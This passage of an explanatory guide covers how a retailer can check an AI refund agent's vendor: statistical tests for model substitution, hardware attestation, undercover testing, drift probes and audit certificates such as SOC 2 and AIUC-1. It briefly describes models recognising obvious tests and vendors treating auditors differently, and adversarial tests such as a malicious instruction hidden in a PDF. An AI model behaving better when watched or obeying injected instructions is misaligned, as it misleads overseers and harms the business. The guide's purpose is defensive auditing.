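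The auditor checks whether the difference could be due to chance by repeatedly shuffling the labels "service" and "reference" and recalculating the difference. Cai and colleagues tested this method with 25 prompts and answers of up to 50 tokens (words or parts of words). When 20% of the answers came from a quantized copy, it detected the substitution about 5% of the time, which is no better than its false alarm rate. For smaller models, it detected less than 20% of substitutions even when every answer came from the quantized copy.

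Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that uses ordinary questions and asks each one only once, which makes it harder for a provider to recognize:

1. The auditor draws 100 questions from real chats.
2. The service answers each question once, and the reference copy answers it 100 times.
3. For every answer, the auditor looks up how highly the reference model had ranked each word as the next one, and averages the logarithms of those ranks.
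4. The auditor finds where the service's score falls among the 100 reference scores for the same question, as a percentile.
5. If the two models are identical, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100. A standard statistical test (Cramér–von Mises) checks whether they are.

The new test detected 4-bit copies of three small models 39% to 64% of the time, averaged over every share of requests the provider could divert to the copy, from 0% to 100%. Model equality testing detected them 21% to 63% of the time with the same number of questions to the service. A test would also average 39% if it detected nothing until the provider diverted 61% of requests and always detected the copy after that. For the more precise 8-bit copies, the new test's averages were only 5% to 13%.

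### How partial diversion hides a substitute

Suppose a provider diverts a share d of requests to a substitute model, and each of the substitute's answers has a probability t of looking suspicious. The auditor then needs about 3 / (d × t) requests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one suspicious answer. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) measured a t of 0.42 for a 4-bit copy of a very small model on a well-chosen question. With that t, the auditor needs about 72 requests if the provider diverts 10% of them, and about 710 if it diverts 1%.

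These figures are optimistic because the test can also flag answers from the correct system. The paper uses a minimum false-positive rate of about 5%. At that rate, a service that diverts no requests would have three or four answers flagged in 72 requests, and the auditor would need roughly 500 requests to distinguish it reliably from one that diverts 10%.

Honest hosts also run the same model with different settings and hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), by TokenRhythm Technologies, adjusted the two older tests so that they would not flag such hosts. After the adjustment, neither test detected anything when 10% of 200 requests were diverted. The company's own method first makes one adjustment for the whole batch of answers, assuming that a host's settings shift them all together. It then counts the answers that the claimed model would still have been very unlikely to write. An audit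 of 200 requests cost less than $0.16 in service charges, and the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 services that the company classed as honest.

The following detection rates are for services claiming to run the model Qwen3.8-27B, with requests sent the way a typical user would send them.

| Model answering the diverted requests | 5% diverted, 200 requests | 10% diverted, 200 requests | 25% diverted, 200 requests | 10% diverted, 400 requests |
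|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller sibling | 69% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, on an outside host | 19% | 69% | 98% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, on its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% | 0% |

The last two rows show the same model on different hosts, so the test's success seems to depend heavily on the host's settings as well as on the model. A clean result can't rule out that the model was swapped for its previous release.

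Many agents return actions with little or no text, so these tests have little to compare. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares tool choices instead, because models have stable preferences among equally suitable tools. It puts a model in 20 situations that each offer several such tools, for example three ways to create a calendar entry, and repeats each situation 50 times. The 1,000 requests cost less than $1, and the test distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 models. Hidden instructions caused a false alarm in 1 of 15 trials, compared with 10 for model equality testing and 8 for the rank-based test.

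The tool test is weak at detecting partial diversion. It passed a service that sent half its requests to GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o, and another that sent 60% to GPT-5.4 mini instead of GPT-5.4. Wang and colleagues point out that a dishonest vendor must serve the real model for a large share of requests to pass, but diverting half the traffic still saves a lot of money.

The refund agent comes with fixed tools and instructions, so the retailer can't run this test unless the vendor gives it direct access to the model. The retailer can apply the same idea to the whole agent if the vendor keeps the tested release running as a reference. It sends the same refund requests to the tested release and the one in use, then compares how often each checks the parcel's tracking, asks for a photograph or pays the refund.

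### Services that delivered something else

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) proposes identifying models by the numbers they choose most often when asked for random ones. It reports that Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that the answers from 11 did not match the published model. But a mismatch can have a harmless cause. When Zhu and colleagues checked live services, model equality testing flagged one of them every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each answer. After they restored the space, the test flagged the service 21% of the time.

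In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. They found 17 of these services in use in 187 research papers and tested eight models on each of three of them. In 11 of the 24 cases, a fingerprinting test matched the answers to a different model from the one advertised. Two resellers' "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. When services ran the advertised model in controlled trials, the test wrongly found a mismatch 3% of the time, so false alarms probably explain few of the 11 mismatches.

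Cost-cutting doesn't explain all the mismatches either. In four of the 11 cases, the match was a larger or newer model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. The worst drop in quality came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which passed the fingerprinting test at all three resellers. It answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues could not establish why. Buyers therefore have good reason to test the quality of the answers as well as the identity of the model.

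These resellers operate in a gray market, and most don't disclose who runs them, so the results are weak evidence about established vendors. But established vendors' systems can also degrade by accident. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) reports that a bug degraded a small percentage of requests to its Claude Sonnet 4 model from August 5 to September 4, 2025. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, put the peak share at 16% and note that the problem went undetected for weeks. InfoQ (2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs, including one that misrouted requests, and quotes Anthropic's statement that it never lowers quality because of demand.

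### Hardware attestation

Hardware attestation is a cryptographic statement from a chip about which software it is running. It is unrelated to an accountant's attestation report. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor that even the server's operator can't secretly alter. The process has four steps:

1. **Measure the software.** When the server starts, the hardware computes a hash of what it loads. This has to cover the program, its settings and the model.
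2. **Sign the measurement.** The chip signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built in. The signed statement also includes a random number that the retailer has just sent, so that the vendor can't reuse an old statement, and a public key that the protected software has just created.
3. **Verify it.** The retailer checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with the one in the release record.
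4. **Tie it to the responses.** The protected software signs every response with the secret counterpart of its public key. Without this step, the vendor could attest one server and answer customers from another.

Unlike the statistical tests, this can expose a single diverted request, because the response would lack a valid signature. It also appears to slow the server only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran a small model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without the protection. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected server produced 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to begin answering (79 milliseconds instead of 68). With one request at a time, it produced 15% less text per second. They did not measure a large model spread across many chips.

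Adoption is the greater obstacle. The vendor or its model host needs suitable hardware and has to offer attestation. Somebody also has to inspect the software that the hash identifies, because a program that forwards every request to a cheaper model elsewhere can also pass attestation. The retailer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

A valid attestation proves which software ran, but an agent that pays wrong refunds will still pay them on attested hardware. The attestation also doesn't cover tools outside the protected server, so the delivery company's tracking system can return false data and the payment system can pay twice. The retailer therefore still needs its own ledger and sampling audits.

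Cryptographic proofs of inference could remove the need to trust the chip. A zero-knowledge proof lets a provider prove that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model. Cai and colleagues judged in 2025 that the overhead for large models was still substantial. A retailer whose vendor offers such proofs should ask how long each one takes and what it costs per response for the full-size model in use.

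### Undercover customers

The vendor can't single out a test customer it doesn't know about. The retailer can arrange this fairly easily because it controls the shop:

1. It takes 600 refund scenarios from past records, each with a known correct outcome.
2. It assigns half of them at random to an announced test account and half to undercover testers.
3. The undercover testers place real orders with ordinary accounts, cards and addresses, and contact the agent at different times over a month. They write as customers do, because a model may itself recognize an obvious test.
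4. Before the month begins, the retailer gives an outsider a sealed list of the undercover accounts. This prevents anyone from relabeling a real failure as a test afterward.
5. The same reviewers grade both groups without knowing which is which.

Suppose the agent makes 2 wrong decisions in the 300 announced conversations and 15 in the 300 undercover ones. If it behaved the same way in both, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The comparison works because the same cases go through both channels, as with the Volkswagens tested in the laboratory and on the road.

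The retailer should leave undercover test conversations out of the agent's overall error rate, since it chose the scenarios. The contract should permit these tests in general terms without giving dates, and few people at the retailer should know about the tests.

### Fixed probes for detecting drift

Weekly undercover tests would be expensive. Between larger tests, the retailer can check for changes without a reference copy by sending the same small set of requests, called probes, at regular intervals and comparing the answers with earlier ones.

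To detect changes to a model, Chauvin and colleagues look for prompts on which its two most likely first words are almost tied, because even a tiny change to the model can change which one it picks. They find these prompts by sending random ones three times each, with randomness at its lowest setting, and keeping those that produce different answers. For most of the services they tested, this took fewer than 1,500 requests. Later checks cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier methods that also use only the output. They tried the method on 131 services.

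An earlier method, from *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), tracks the probability a model assigns to a single word. It can detect a single step of additional training, but many services don't disclose these probabilities. The newer method performs about as well without them.

For the refund agent, the equivalent is a borderline request, such as a return one day late with a plausible excuse. Suppose the agent approved the refund in 50 of 100 trials at launch and 70 of 100 in June. Chance would rarely cause a shift that large. A request that the agent always approves could stay at 100 out of 100 through the same change. If the retailer checks 50 borderline requests separately every week at the usual 5% threshold, it will get two or three false alarms a week, so it should combine the results into one test or set a stricter threshold.

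Drift checks show that something changed, but not whether the agent got better or worse. Even a harmless hardware change can set off an alert. The checks also miss faults that occur only in situations the probes don't cover. Anthropic's memory bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and its internal tests didn't reproduce it at first. The retailer's probes should include a customer who stops replying and comes back later.

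### Signs that auditors get special treatment

A vendor could give recognized auditors a better model, more computing time or human attention. Several patterns in the records would suggest this:

- Announced tests go better than undercover ones on the same scenarios.
- The agent does well on probes the vendor has seen and worse on new ones. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices, and it passed the test on the situations it had trained on but failed on unseen ones.
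- For the same requests, response times or computing charges differ between auditors' accounts and customers' accounts.
- Release numbers or hardware signatures are missing more often from ordinary runs.

Each can have an innocent cause. Test accounts often have short order histories, which make cases easier, and a service may reuse a stored answer to a repeated question. The retailer can separate these explanations by swapping the scenarios between the two kinds of account and running them again. If the auditors' accounts still get better results with either set of scenarios, the retailer should ask the vendor for the rules that decide which system handles each request and for the complete run records from both groups of accounts.

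## Reading SOC 2 reports and AI agent certificates

Undercover orders and statistical comparisons take time and money, so the retailer may prefer to rely on an examination someone else has already done. The refund agent's vendor shows two badges on its website, "SOC 2" and "AIUC-1 certified". SOC 2 is an accountant's examination of a company's controls, and AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents. Both can save the retailer some work, but neither includes an estimate of how often the agent pays a wrong refund.

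### Inside a SOC 2 report

SOC stands for System and Organization Controls. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the main professional body for US accountants, writes the criteria, and the vendor hires an independent accounting firm to do the examination. The firm then issues an attestation report, which is a formal opinion on the vendor's statement about its own system or controls. The report is not a certificate, though many vendors call themselves "SOC 2 certified".

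A control is a procedure that prevents or catches a problem, such as a rule that a manager must approve every change to the agent's instructions. A full report has four main parts:

1. In the description, the vendor's management sets out what the system does, which software, people and data it uses, and what the vendor has promised its customers.
2. In the assertion, management states that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the AICPA's criteria.
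3. In the opinion, the accountant states whether management is right.
4. A long table lists the controls, how the accountant tested each one, and the results.

The SOC 2 criteria fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*).

| Category | Aim of the controls | Example for the refund agent |
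|---|---|---|
| Security | Keep unauthorized people out | Only named employees can edit the agent's instructions |
| Availability | Keep the system running as promised | A second server takes over during an outage |
| Processing integrity | Process requests completely, accurately, on time and with authorization | A program compares the refunds the agent requested with those paid |
| Confidentiality | Protect business secrets | The vendor encrypts the retailer's fraud rules |
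| Privacy | Handle personal data as promised | The vendor deletes chats after the agreed time |

Practically every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor decides whether to add the other four categories: availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A vendor can therefore have a clean SOC 2 report even though no accountant has checked whether its system processes data accurately.

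The vendor also chooses between two types of report. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a single date, so a control that the vendor introduced the week before can pass. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, typically between three months and a year. Nexurion's *SOC 2 Type 1 & 2* advises many companies to plan directly for a Type 2, so a vendor that has had only a Type 1 for two years should be able to explain why.

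An unqualified opinion means that the accountant found no material problem. A qualified opinion means that the accountant has a reservation about some part of the system, and an adverse opinion means that the accountant rejects management's assertion. An accountant who could not get enough evidence gives no opinion. As ControlForge's *SOC 2* points out, the framework itself sets no penalty for a bad opinion, so any consequences have to come from customers.

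An accountant can give an unqualified opinion even when some tests failed. Accountants call these failures exceptions. Suppose the accountant examines 25 changes to the agent's instructions and finds three that nobody approved. The opinion can still be unqualified if another control, such as a weekly review of all changes, would have caught a bad change. The retailer won't learn about the three changes unless it reads the table of tests.

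The opinion also may not cover controls that other companies run. If the vendor rents its model from a host, the vendor's management can leave the host's controls out of the examination, which is called a carve-out. The accountant then checks at most how the vendor supervises the host, and the retailer needs the host's own report for the rest. The customer is responsible for other controls. For example, the report may assume that the retailer keeps the returns policy up to date and reviews refunds above $500 every day. If the retailer does neither, the vendor's controls may not be enough, even if they all worked.

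### A perfect control and 400 wrong refunds

Suppose the retailer gives customers 30 days to return an order, or 60 days if they bought it during the holidays. In November, a vendor employee adds the 60-day rule to the agent's instructions but forgets to limit it to holiday orders. A second employee tests the new text on ten holiday orders, gets the right answer each time, and approves it. From then on, the agent also refunds ordinary orders that are 31 to 60 days old. It pays 400 such refunds a month, or 2 per 1,000 conversations, which is twice the rate the vendor claims for all errors combined.

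The vendor's control requires a second employee to test and approve every change before release. The accountant's sample of 25 changes includes this one. The file contains a test and an approval, so the accountant correctly records no exception. The control worked, because its purpose was to make sure that somebody checked the change. The accountant had no reason to compare the agent's refunds with the returns policy.

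The report is still useful to the retailer. It is evidence that an outsider can't easily rewrite the instructions, and the approval file will show when the fault began. If the accountant also tested who can alter the run logs, the retailer has more reason to trust those logs in a sampling audit.

### Could processing integrity cover the agent's behavior?

Processing integrity is the category closest to the retailer's concern, but the accountant judges accuracy against the vendor's own objectives, including its promises to customers. So a vendor that promises only to "process refund requests according to the customer's settings" is held to a very low standard.

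The accounting firm Baker Tilly suggests controls an AI company could include in this category, such as logging a model's output errors and continuously assessing its accuracy and drift. These would help, but a vendor could faithfully assess accuracy every day and still have an inaccurate model.

The processing integrity category would be much more informative if the vendor promised in its description fewer than 1 wrong refund in 1,000 conversations, and its controls included a monthly sampling audit. The accountant could then check whether the vendor drew the samples at random, graded them as described and acted when the rate was too high. This would cover the agent's behavior only indirectly, because the accountant's opinion would be about how the vendor measures and controls the rate. The retailer would still have to ask for the rate itself.

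Accountants can also examine the wrong-refund rate itself. The attestation standards behind SOC 2 apply to many other kinds of statement, so the vendor could state that its rate in March was below 1 in 1,000 and hire an accountant to examine that claim. In a simpler arrangement called agreed-upon procedures, the retailer and the vendor specify the steps, such as drawing 3,000 runs from a frozen list and matching each refund to the payment ledger. The accountant carries them out and reports the findings without giving an opinion. Either would be better evidence for the retailer's purpose than a SOC 2 report, but the vendor probably has neither, so someone would have to pay for one.

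### AI in the SOC 2 criteria

The current criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA last revised the accompanying guidance in 2022. The criteria were still in force in August 2026, according to the consulting firm Tevora (2026). Schellman, an audit firm, acknowledges that they were not designed to fully cover AI-specific risks. Accountants can still apply the general criteria to an agent, for example by testing who may change its instructions, but none specifically addresses how a model behaves.

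In October 2026 the AICPA published a draft that would add AI to the guidance. Umesh reports that the draft has new "points of focus" on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning, training data, disclosure of AI-generated outputs and the risks of automated decisions. The AICPA is taking comments until January 15, 2027. If it approves the changes, they will apply to examinations that start on or after December 31, 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. In November the AICPA also proposed new criteria for management's description, which are covered in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026).

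Points of focus are suggestions about what to consider under each criterion. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that a company's controls don't have to address every point, as long as they meet the criterion as a whole. Under the new guidance, a vendor could therefore still get an unqualified opinion without a specific control against prompt manipulation, if the accountant accepted its other controls as sufficient.

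Accountants can examine AI without waiting for the new guidance. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting*, a training session for companies and auditors, lists model reliability and data quality among the AI risks to consider in SOC reports. A vendor that already advertises a "SOC 2 report covering AI" should be able to point to the AI controls in the accountant's table of tests.

### What AIUC-1 requires

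The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents, in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had just raised $15 million to build insurance, audits and certification for these agents. Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard contains more than 50 controls in six domains: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so the retailer should check which edition the vendor met.

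The reliability domain matters most for refunds. Aguardic, a software vendor, lists four mandatory requirements in it: safeguards against hallucinations, limits on unsafe tool calls, and a third-party test of each. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* has the full text of the last requirement, D004. At least every three months, outside experts must evaluate whether the agent's tool calls take unauthorized actions, reach restricted information or go beyond the agent's intended scope. The evidence is typically a report on the risks tested, the method, the findings and the progress of repairs. For the refund agent, a tester might pose as a manager who approves a $900 refund, or ask the agent to pay a different card.

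The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, describes the stages of certification. First, AIUC's staff help the vendor close gaps between its practices and the standard. AIUC then tests the agent with adversarial scenarios designed to make it misbehave. Finally, an auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the vendor conforms. The audit is annual, and AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter. If the vendor releases a new version of the agent every two weeks, roughly one version in six will be in use during a retest.

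The Cloud Security Alliance writes that these tests evaluate "system performance in production", which means the testers attack the live system. Fieldguide, which sells a certified product, gives the example of slipping a malicious instruction into a PDF that a client uploads. Testing the live system is better than testing a sandbox because it includes the real configuration, but the testers still write the requests. AIUC-1 also requires risk monitoring, so the vendor should be watching its own traffic, but it doesn't appear to require anyone to grade a random sample of customers' runs and estimate a failure rate.

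The difference matters because attacks and ordinary mistakes can produce very different numbers of errors. Suppose that 200 of the month's 200,000 conversations are attempts to trick the refund agent, and 5% of them succeed, producing ten wrong refunds. If the agent also misreads the gift card rules in 400 ordinary conversations, stopping every attack would lower the error count from 410 to 400. The ten attacks may still cost more, since fraudsters go after large refunds, so the retailer needs both the adversarial tests and the sampling audit.

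AIUC-1 doesn't help verify the claim that the agent resolves 70% of conversations. The *AIUC-1 Certification* page for Fin, Intercom's customer service agent, lists the common risks in customer service as data leakage, hallucinations, prompt injection (text that tricks a model into following an attacker's instructions), unsafe tool calls, harmful outputs and weak escalation controls. A vendor could manage all of these risks well and still count conversations as resolved when customers gave up.

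### 900 tests and 2,000 scenarios

KPMG (2026) announced in August that aIQ Capture, one of its AI products, had undergone more than 900 technical tests for AIUC-1. UiPath, which sells automation software, claimed "more than 2,000 enterprise risk scenarios" when it got its certificate in March, according to ai-era.pages.dev's *AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki that quotes the company's announcement.

UiPath's agents didn't necessarily pass a test twice as hard, because a scenario and a test may be different units. One scenario in five wordings could count as one or as five. The totals also don't separate tests of actions, such as payments, from tests for offensive language or false statements. For the refund agent, 50 tests of the payment tool would be more useful than 2,000 tests of whether it gives medical advice.

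The number of times each attack was tested also matters, because an agent can respond differently to the same attack. An agent that resists an attack 95% of the time will usually pass a single test, but a fraudster who can try 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95^20).

Neither total shows how many tests the product failed at first. A vendor shouldn't lose credit for fixing faults and retesting, but if the retest used the same scenarios, the vendor may have fixed only the faults those scenarios exposed. The retailer should ask how many tests the product failed in each round, whether the retest used new scenarios, and which faults remained when AIUC issued the certificate.

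Finally, even 3,000 clean adversarial tests wouldn't support "fewer than 1 in 1,000", because nobody drew them at random from customers' conversations.

### AIUC's several roles

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance that certified companies can buy. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates conflicts of interest at every step. A strict standard, for example, would leave AIUC with fewer certificates to issue and so fewer companies to insure. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings, which bond issuers pay for and which were inflated before the 2008 financial crisis.

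Outside accreditation of auditors would be one safeguard. AIUC itself accredited both Schellman (2026), which became the first AIUC-1 auditor in February, and Sensiba (2026), an accounting firm that received full accreditation in November. ANAB, a separate US accreditation body, accredits Sensiba for audits under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI.

AIUC's founders answer that their insurance business gives them the opposite incentive, because losses on certified agents would cost AIUC money. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* similarly argues that auditors chosen by AI developers have a conflict of interest, while insurers put their own capital behind their assessments. AIUC-1 combines the two arrangements, since the vendor still picks its auditor.

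The founders have a point, since rating agencies didn't have to pay when the bonds they rated defaulted. But the strength of AIUC's incentive depends on how much of the loss it bears. The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reports that AIUC provides the policies in partnership with some of the largest insurance companies. If the partners carry most of the risk, AIUC's incentive is weaker, though the partners then have a reason to check its work.

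The incentive is also stronger for some failures than for others. Suppose a policy pays only for incidents that cost more than $100,000. An agent that leaked every customer's card number would cost the insurer a great deal. One that paid 400 wrong $60 refunds a month would cost the retailer $24,000 a month and the insurer nothing. The retailer should therefore ask for the policy's limits and exclusions, and whether it covers the retailer's losses or only the vendor's.

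### The AICPA and AIUC's joint certification

On October 19, 2026, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organizations call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk of AI systems and agents. It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The AICPA's Journal of Accountancy reports that it is in a pilot phase, with a full launch expected in early 2027.

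The combination makes sense, since an accountant examines the company's controls and AIUC-1 adds tests of the agent. The AICPA's involvement gives AIUC-1 some of the outside authority it lacked, although AIUC keeps its financial interest. But neither contains an error rate, so combining them doesn't by itself produce one. A retailer whose vendor is taking part in the pilot should ask whether anybody graded a random sample of customers' runs, who ran the adversarial tests, and whether customers will receive the detailed results.

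### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organization uses to manage its AI. To get a certificate, the vendor has to show an outside auditor that it assesses risks, sets objectives, monitors results, audits itself and corrects problems. Schellman recommends the standard as a more comprehensive way than SOC 2 to demonstrate trustworthy use of AI, though Schellman sells both kinds of audit.

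A vendor could meet this standard while its agent made 5 wrong refunds per 1,000 conversations, because the standard requires the vendor to notice, assess and work on errors but sets no maximum rate. The retailer can request documents that the management system produces, such as the vendor's objective for refund errors and the findings of its last internal audit. If the vendor has no objective for refund errors, the certificate has little bearing on the purchase.

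| | SOC 2 Type 2 | AIUC-1 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Controls over the system that management describes | The agent that the vendor selects | The organization's management of AI |
| Author of the criteria | AICPA | AIUC | Two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC |
| Who approves the examiner | US states, which license accountants | AIUC | Accreditation bodies such as ANAB |
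| Main evidence | Tests of controls over a period | Adversarial tests and an audit of evidence | An audit of policies, records and routines |
| Estimate of the wrong-refund rate | No | No | No |

Zeltser advises buyers to look for ISO/IEC 42001 as well as AIUC-1, since one covers the management system and the other the agent.

### A reading order for buyers

The retailer should first get the documents behind the badges. Vendors normally share a SOC 2 report under a confidentiality agreement. A vendor that offers only a logo or a SOC 3 report, a short public version without the table of tests, is holding back the most informative part. The Cloud Security Alliance has added AIUC-1 certificates to its public STAR registry, where the retailer can check that a certificate exists, but it still needs the audit report and the test results. It can then read them in this order:

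1. **Scope.** The retailer looks for the refund agent by name. Vendors can certify one product and advertise the whole company. KPMG's announcement, for example, describes the firm as the first of the Big Four accounting firms to achieve certification, and then names the single product that the certificate covers. A badge on a home page leaves out that second part. Scope can also be too narrow within a product. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which tools and data flows to include. If the description covers the chat but not the payment tool, the examination missed the part that moves money.

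2. **Period.** A Type 2 report on April to June contains no evidence about the December rush. Three months is common for a first report, but a vendor that keeps choosing short periods may be avoiding the difficult ones. The retailer should ask for earlier reports and check that their periods join up. Some vendors fill a gap with a "bridge letter" stating that nothing important has changed, but that is the vendor's own statement and no accountant has examined it.

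3. **Version.** The retailer compares the model, instructions and tools in the documents with the current release record. An AIUC-1 certificate reflects the annual audit, so Zeltser recommends asking for the latest quarterly retest. If the vendor replaced the model after that retest, the results describe a different agent.

4. **Exclusions.** These include carved-out subcontractors, the SOC 2 categories that management left out, and the controls that the report assigns to customers. The retailer should give each of its own controls to a named employee. If the vendor carved out the model's host, the retailer requests the host's report and reads it in the same way.

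5. **Exceptions.** The retailer reads every failed test and management's response, even under an unqualified opinion. An office visitor who didn't sign in is unimportant here. An unapproved change to the agent's instructions is a reason to ask what changed and which refunds it affected. A table with no exceptions may reflect good controls or undemanding tests, so the retailer should check what the accountant did. Watching a control work once is weaker evidence than examining 25 cases, and asking an employee about it is weaker still.

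6. **Tests of behavior.** The retailer marks each test in which somebody gave the agent a request or examined what it did with one. Most entries in a SOC 2 report will fail this check. So may parts of an AIUC-1 report, because Zeltser notes that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the safety and society domains. For the tests that remain, the retailer records who chose the requests, how many there were, how many failed, and whether the tester compared the outcome with the payment ledger.

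## Judging the auditor's independence and access

A SOC 2 report is useful only if an accountant did the tests it lists. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that hundreds of companies had reports whose conclusions were written before any accountant looked at the evidence.

### The allegations against Delve

Delve sold software that collects the evidence for a SOC 2 examination and passes it to an accounting firm. According to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), Delve's founders left MIT in 2023, and the company quickly reached a $300 million valuation and joined Y Combinator, a startup accelerator.

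In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous writer who claims to work for a former Delve customer, analyzed 494 draft SOC 2 reports linked from a spreadsheet that Delve had left open to the public. According to DeepDelver, 493 of the drafts contained the same sentence about security software. Some already included the accountant's opinion, tests and results, even though the customer's signature and business description were still blank. DeepDelver alleges that Delve wrote the conclusions and that accounting firms signed them without really checking anything.

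The most striking evidence comes from 259 drafts of Type 2 reports, which cover a period of months. All 259 recorded that the company had had no security incidents and no significant changes in key staff, and the sentence about incidents was missing the same verb in every draft. If each company had a 95% chance of having no significant staff changes during the period, the chance that all 259 had none would be less than 1 in 500,000. The sentences almost certainly came from a template. But these were drafts, and an honest accountant could have replaced the template's text before signing. Settling this would require comparing the signed reports with the accountants' working papers.

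Delve denied the allegations. Its chief executive had already told customers by email that an earlier message making similar claims was false, while admitting that human error had exposed the spreadsheet and its links to draft reports. In a March 20 reply covered in Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve described its templates as "starting points only" and argued that overlap is normal when many clients adopt a standard set of controls. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve also said it had never signed an audit report and that independent auditors were responsible for the final conclusions.

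The first defense explains why the lists of controls match, but not why the test results, which are supposed to be the accountant's own work, are identical. If the second defense is true, the accounting firms are the ones who need to explain the identical results.

Y Combinator dropped Delve, and WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* mentions a class action. The AICPA posted a notice that it was looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed SOC compliance vendor. It promised to act against any members who had broken professional standards, lacked a license or didn't take part in peer review, in which one accounting firm checks another's work. None of these steps established that Delve's reports were false.

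The AICPA has also told peer reviewers to examine more closely firms that produce many SOC 2 reports through such platforms. In Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, an AICPA vice president says some firms rely on the platforms "without applying the professional judgment required by our standards". The *Proposal to Revise Process for Ethics Enforcement and Peer Review* (2026) would have peer review handle complaints about accounting and auditing work that the AICPA's ethics division now investigates, with the aim of fixing problems faster. The drawback is that a firm normally chooses and pays its own peer reviewer.

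### Signs that buyers could have seen

Most of the evidence against Delve came from a leak, but a company that received one of these reports from a vendor could have noticed several things without the leak.

- **Results that don't fit the control.** In every Type 2 draft, the control was that the company had cybersecurity insurance, but the result was that no incidents had occurred. An accountant who had checked for insurance would have mentioned a policy.
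- **Reports that match.** A buyer with two vendors on the same platform could have put their reports side by side. Public pages were also revealing. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, notes DeepDelver's claim that 321 of 322 public security pages hosted by Delve listed identical controls.
- **Speed.** Delve advertised compliance in days. Preparation can be that fast, but a Type 2 report on three months of operation can't be.
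- **An unfamiliar accounting firm.** State law reserves this work for licensed accountants, as Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick‑turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know* explains, so a buyer can look up the license. It should also ask for the firm's latest peer review. Lema's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms* points out that a new firm can sell reports before its first one.
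- **Missing documents.** DeepDelver's employer told customers that it had passed a 200-hour penetration test, a simulated attack by hired experts, when it had run only an automated scan. Many customers never looked at its SOC 2 report. Others asked for proof, and the company lost several deals because it couldn't answer them.

The last sign is the most useful because it requires no knowledge of auditing. For the refund agent, the retailer could pick three tests from the accountant's table and ask the vendor for the evidence behind them. A vendor that passed the tests should have that evidence on file.

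### When the audited company pays

Even a competent, licensed accountant has a reason to go easy on a client that can hire someone else next year. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns that an accountant's independence is also open to question if the platform that refers clients to the accountant promises those clients a favorable outcome.

The vendor's right to choose distorts results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose the refund agent has a fault that each auditor has a 20% chance of missing. If the vendor can try five auditors and show the retailer only the best report, it has a 67% chance of getting a clean one (1 − 0.8^5).

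The best evidence on how to fix this comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the law required many factories to hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year randomized trial with that regulator on 473 plants. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

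1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, so the plant couldn't withhold it.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

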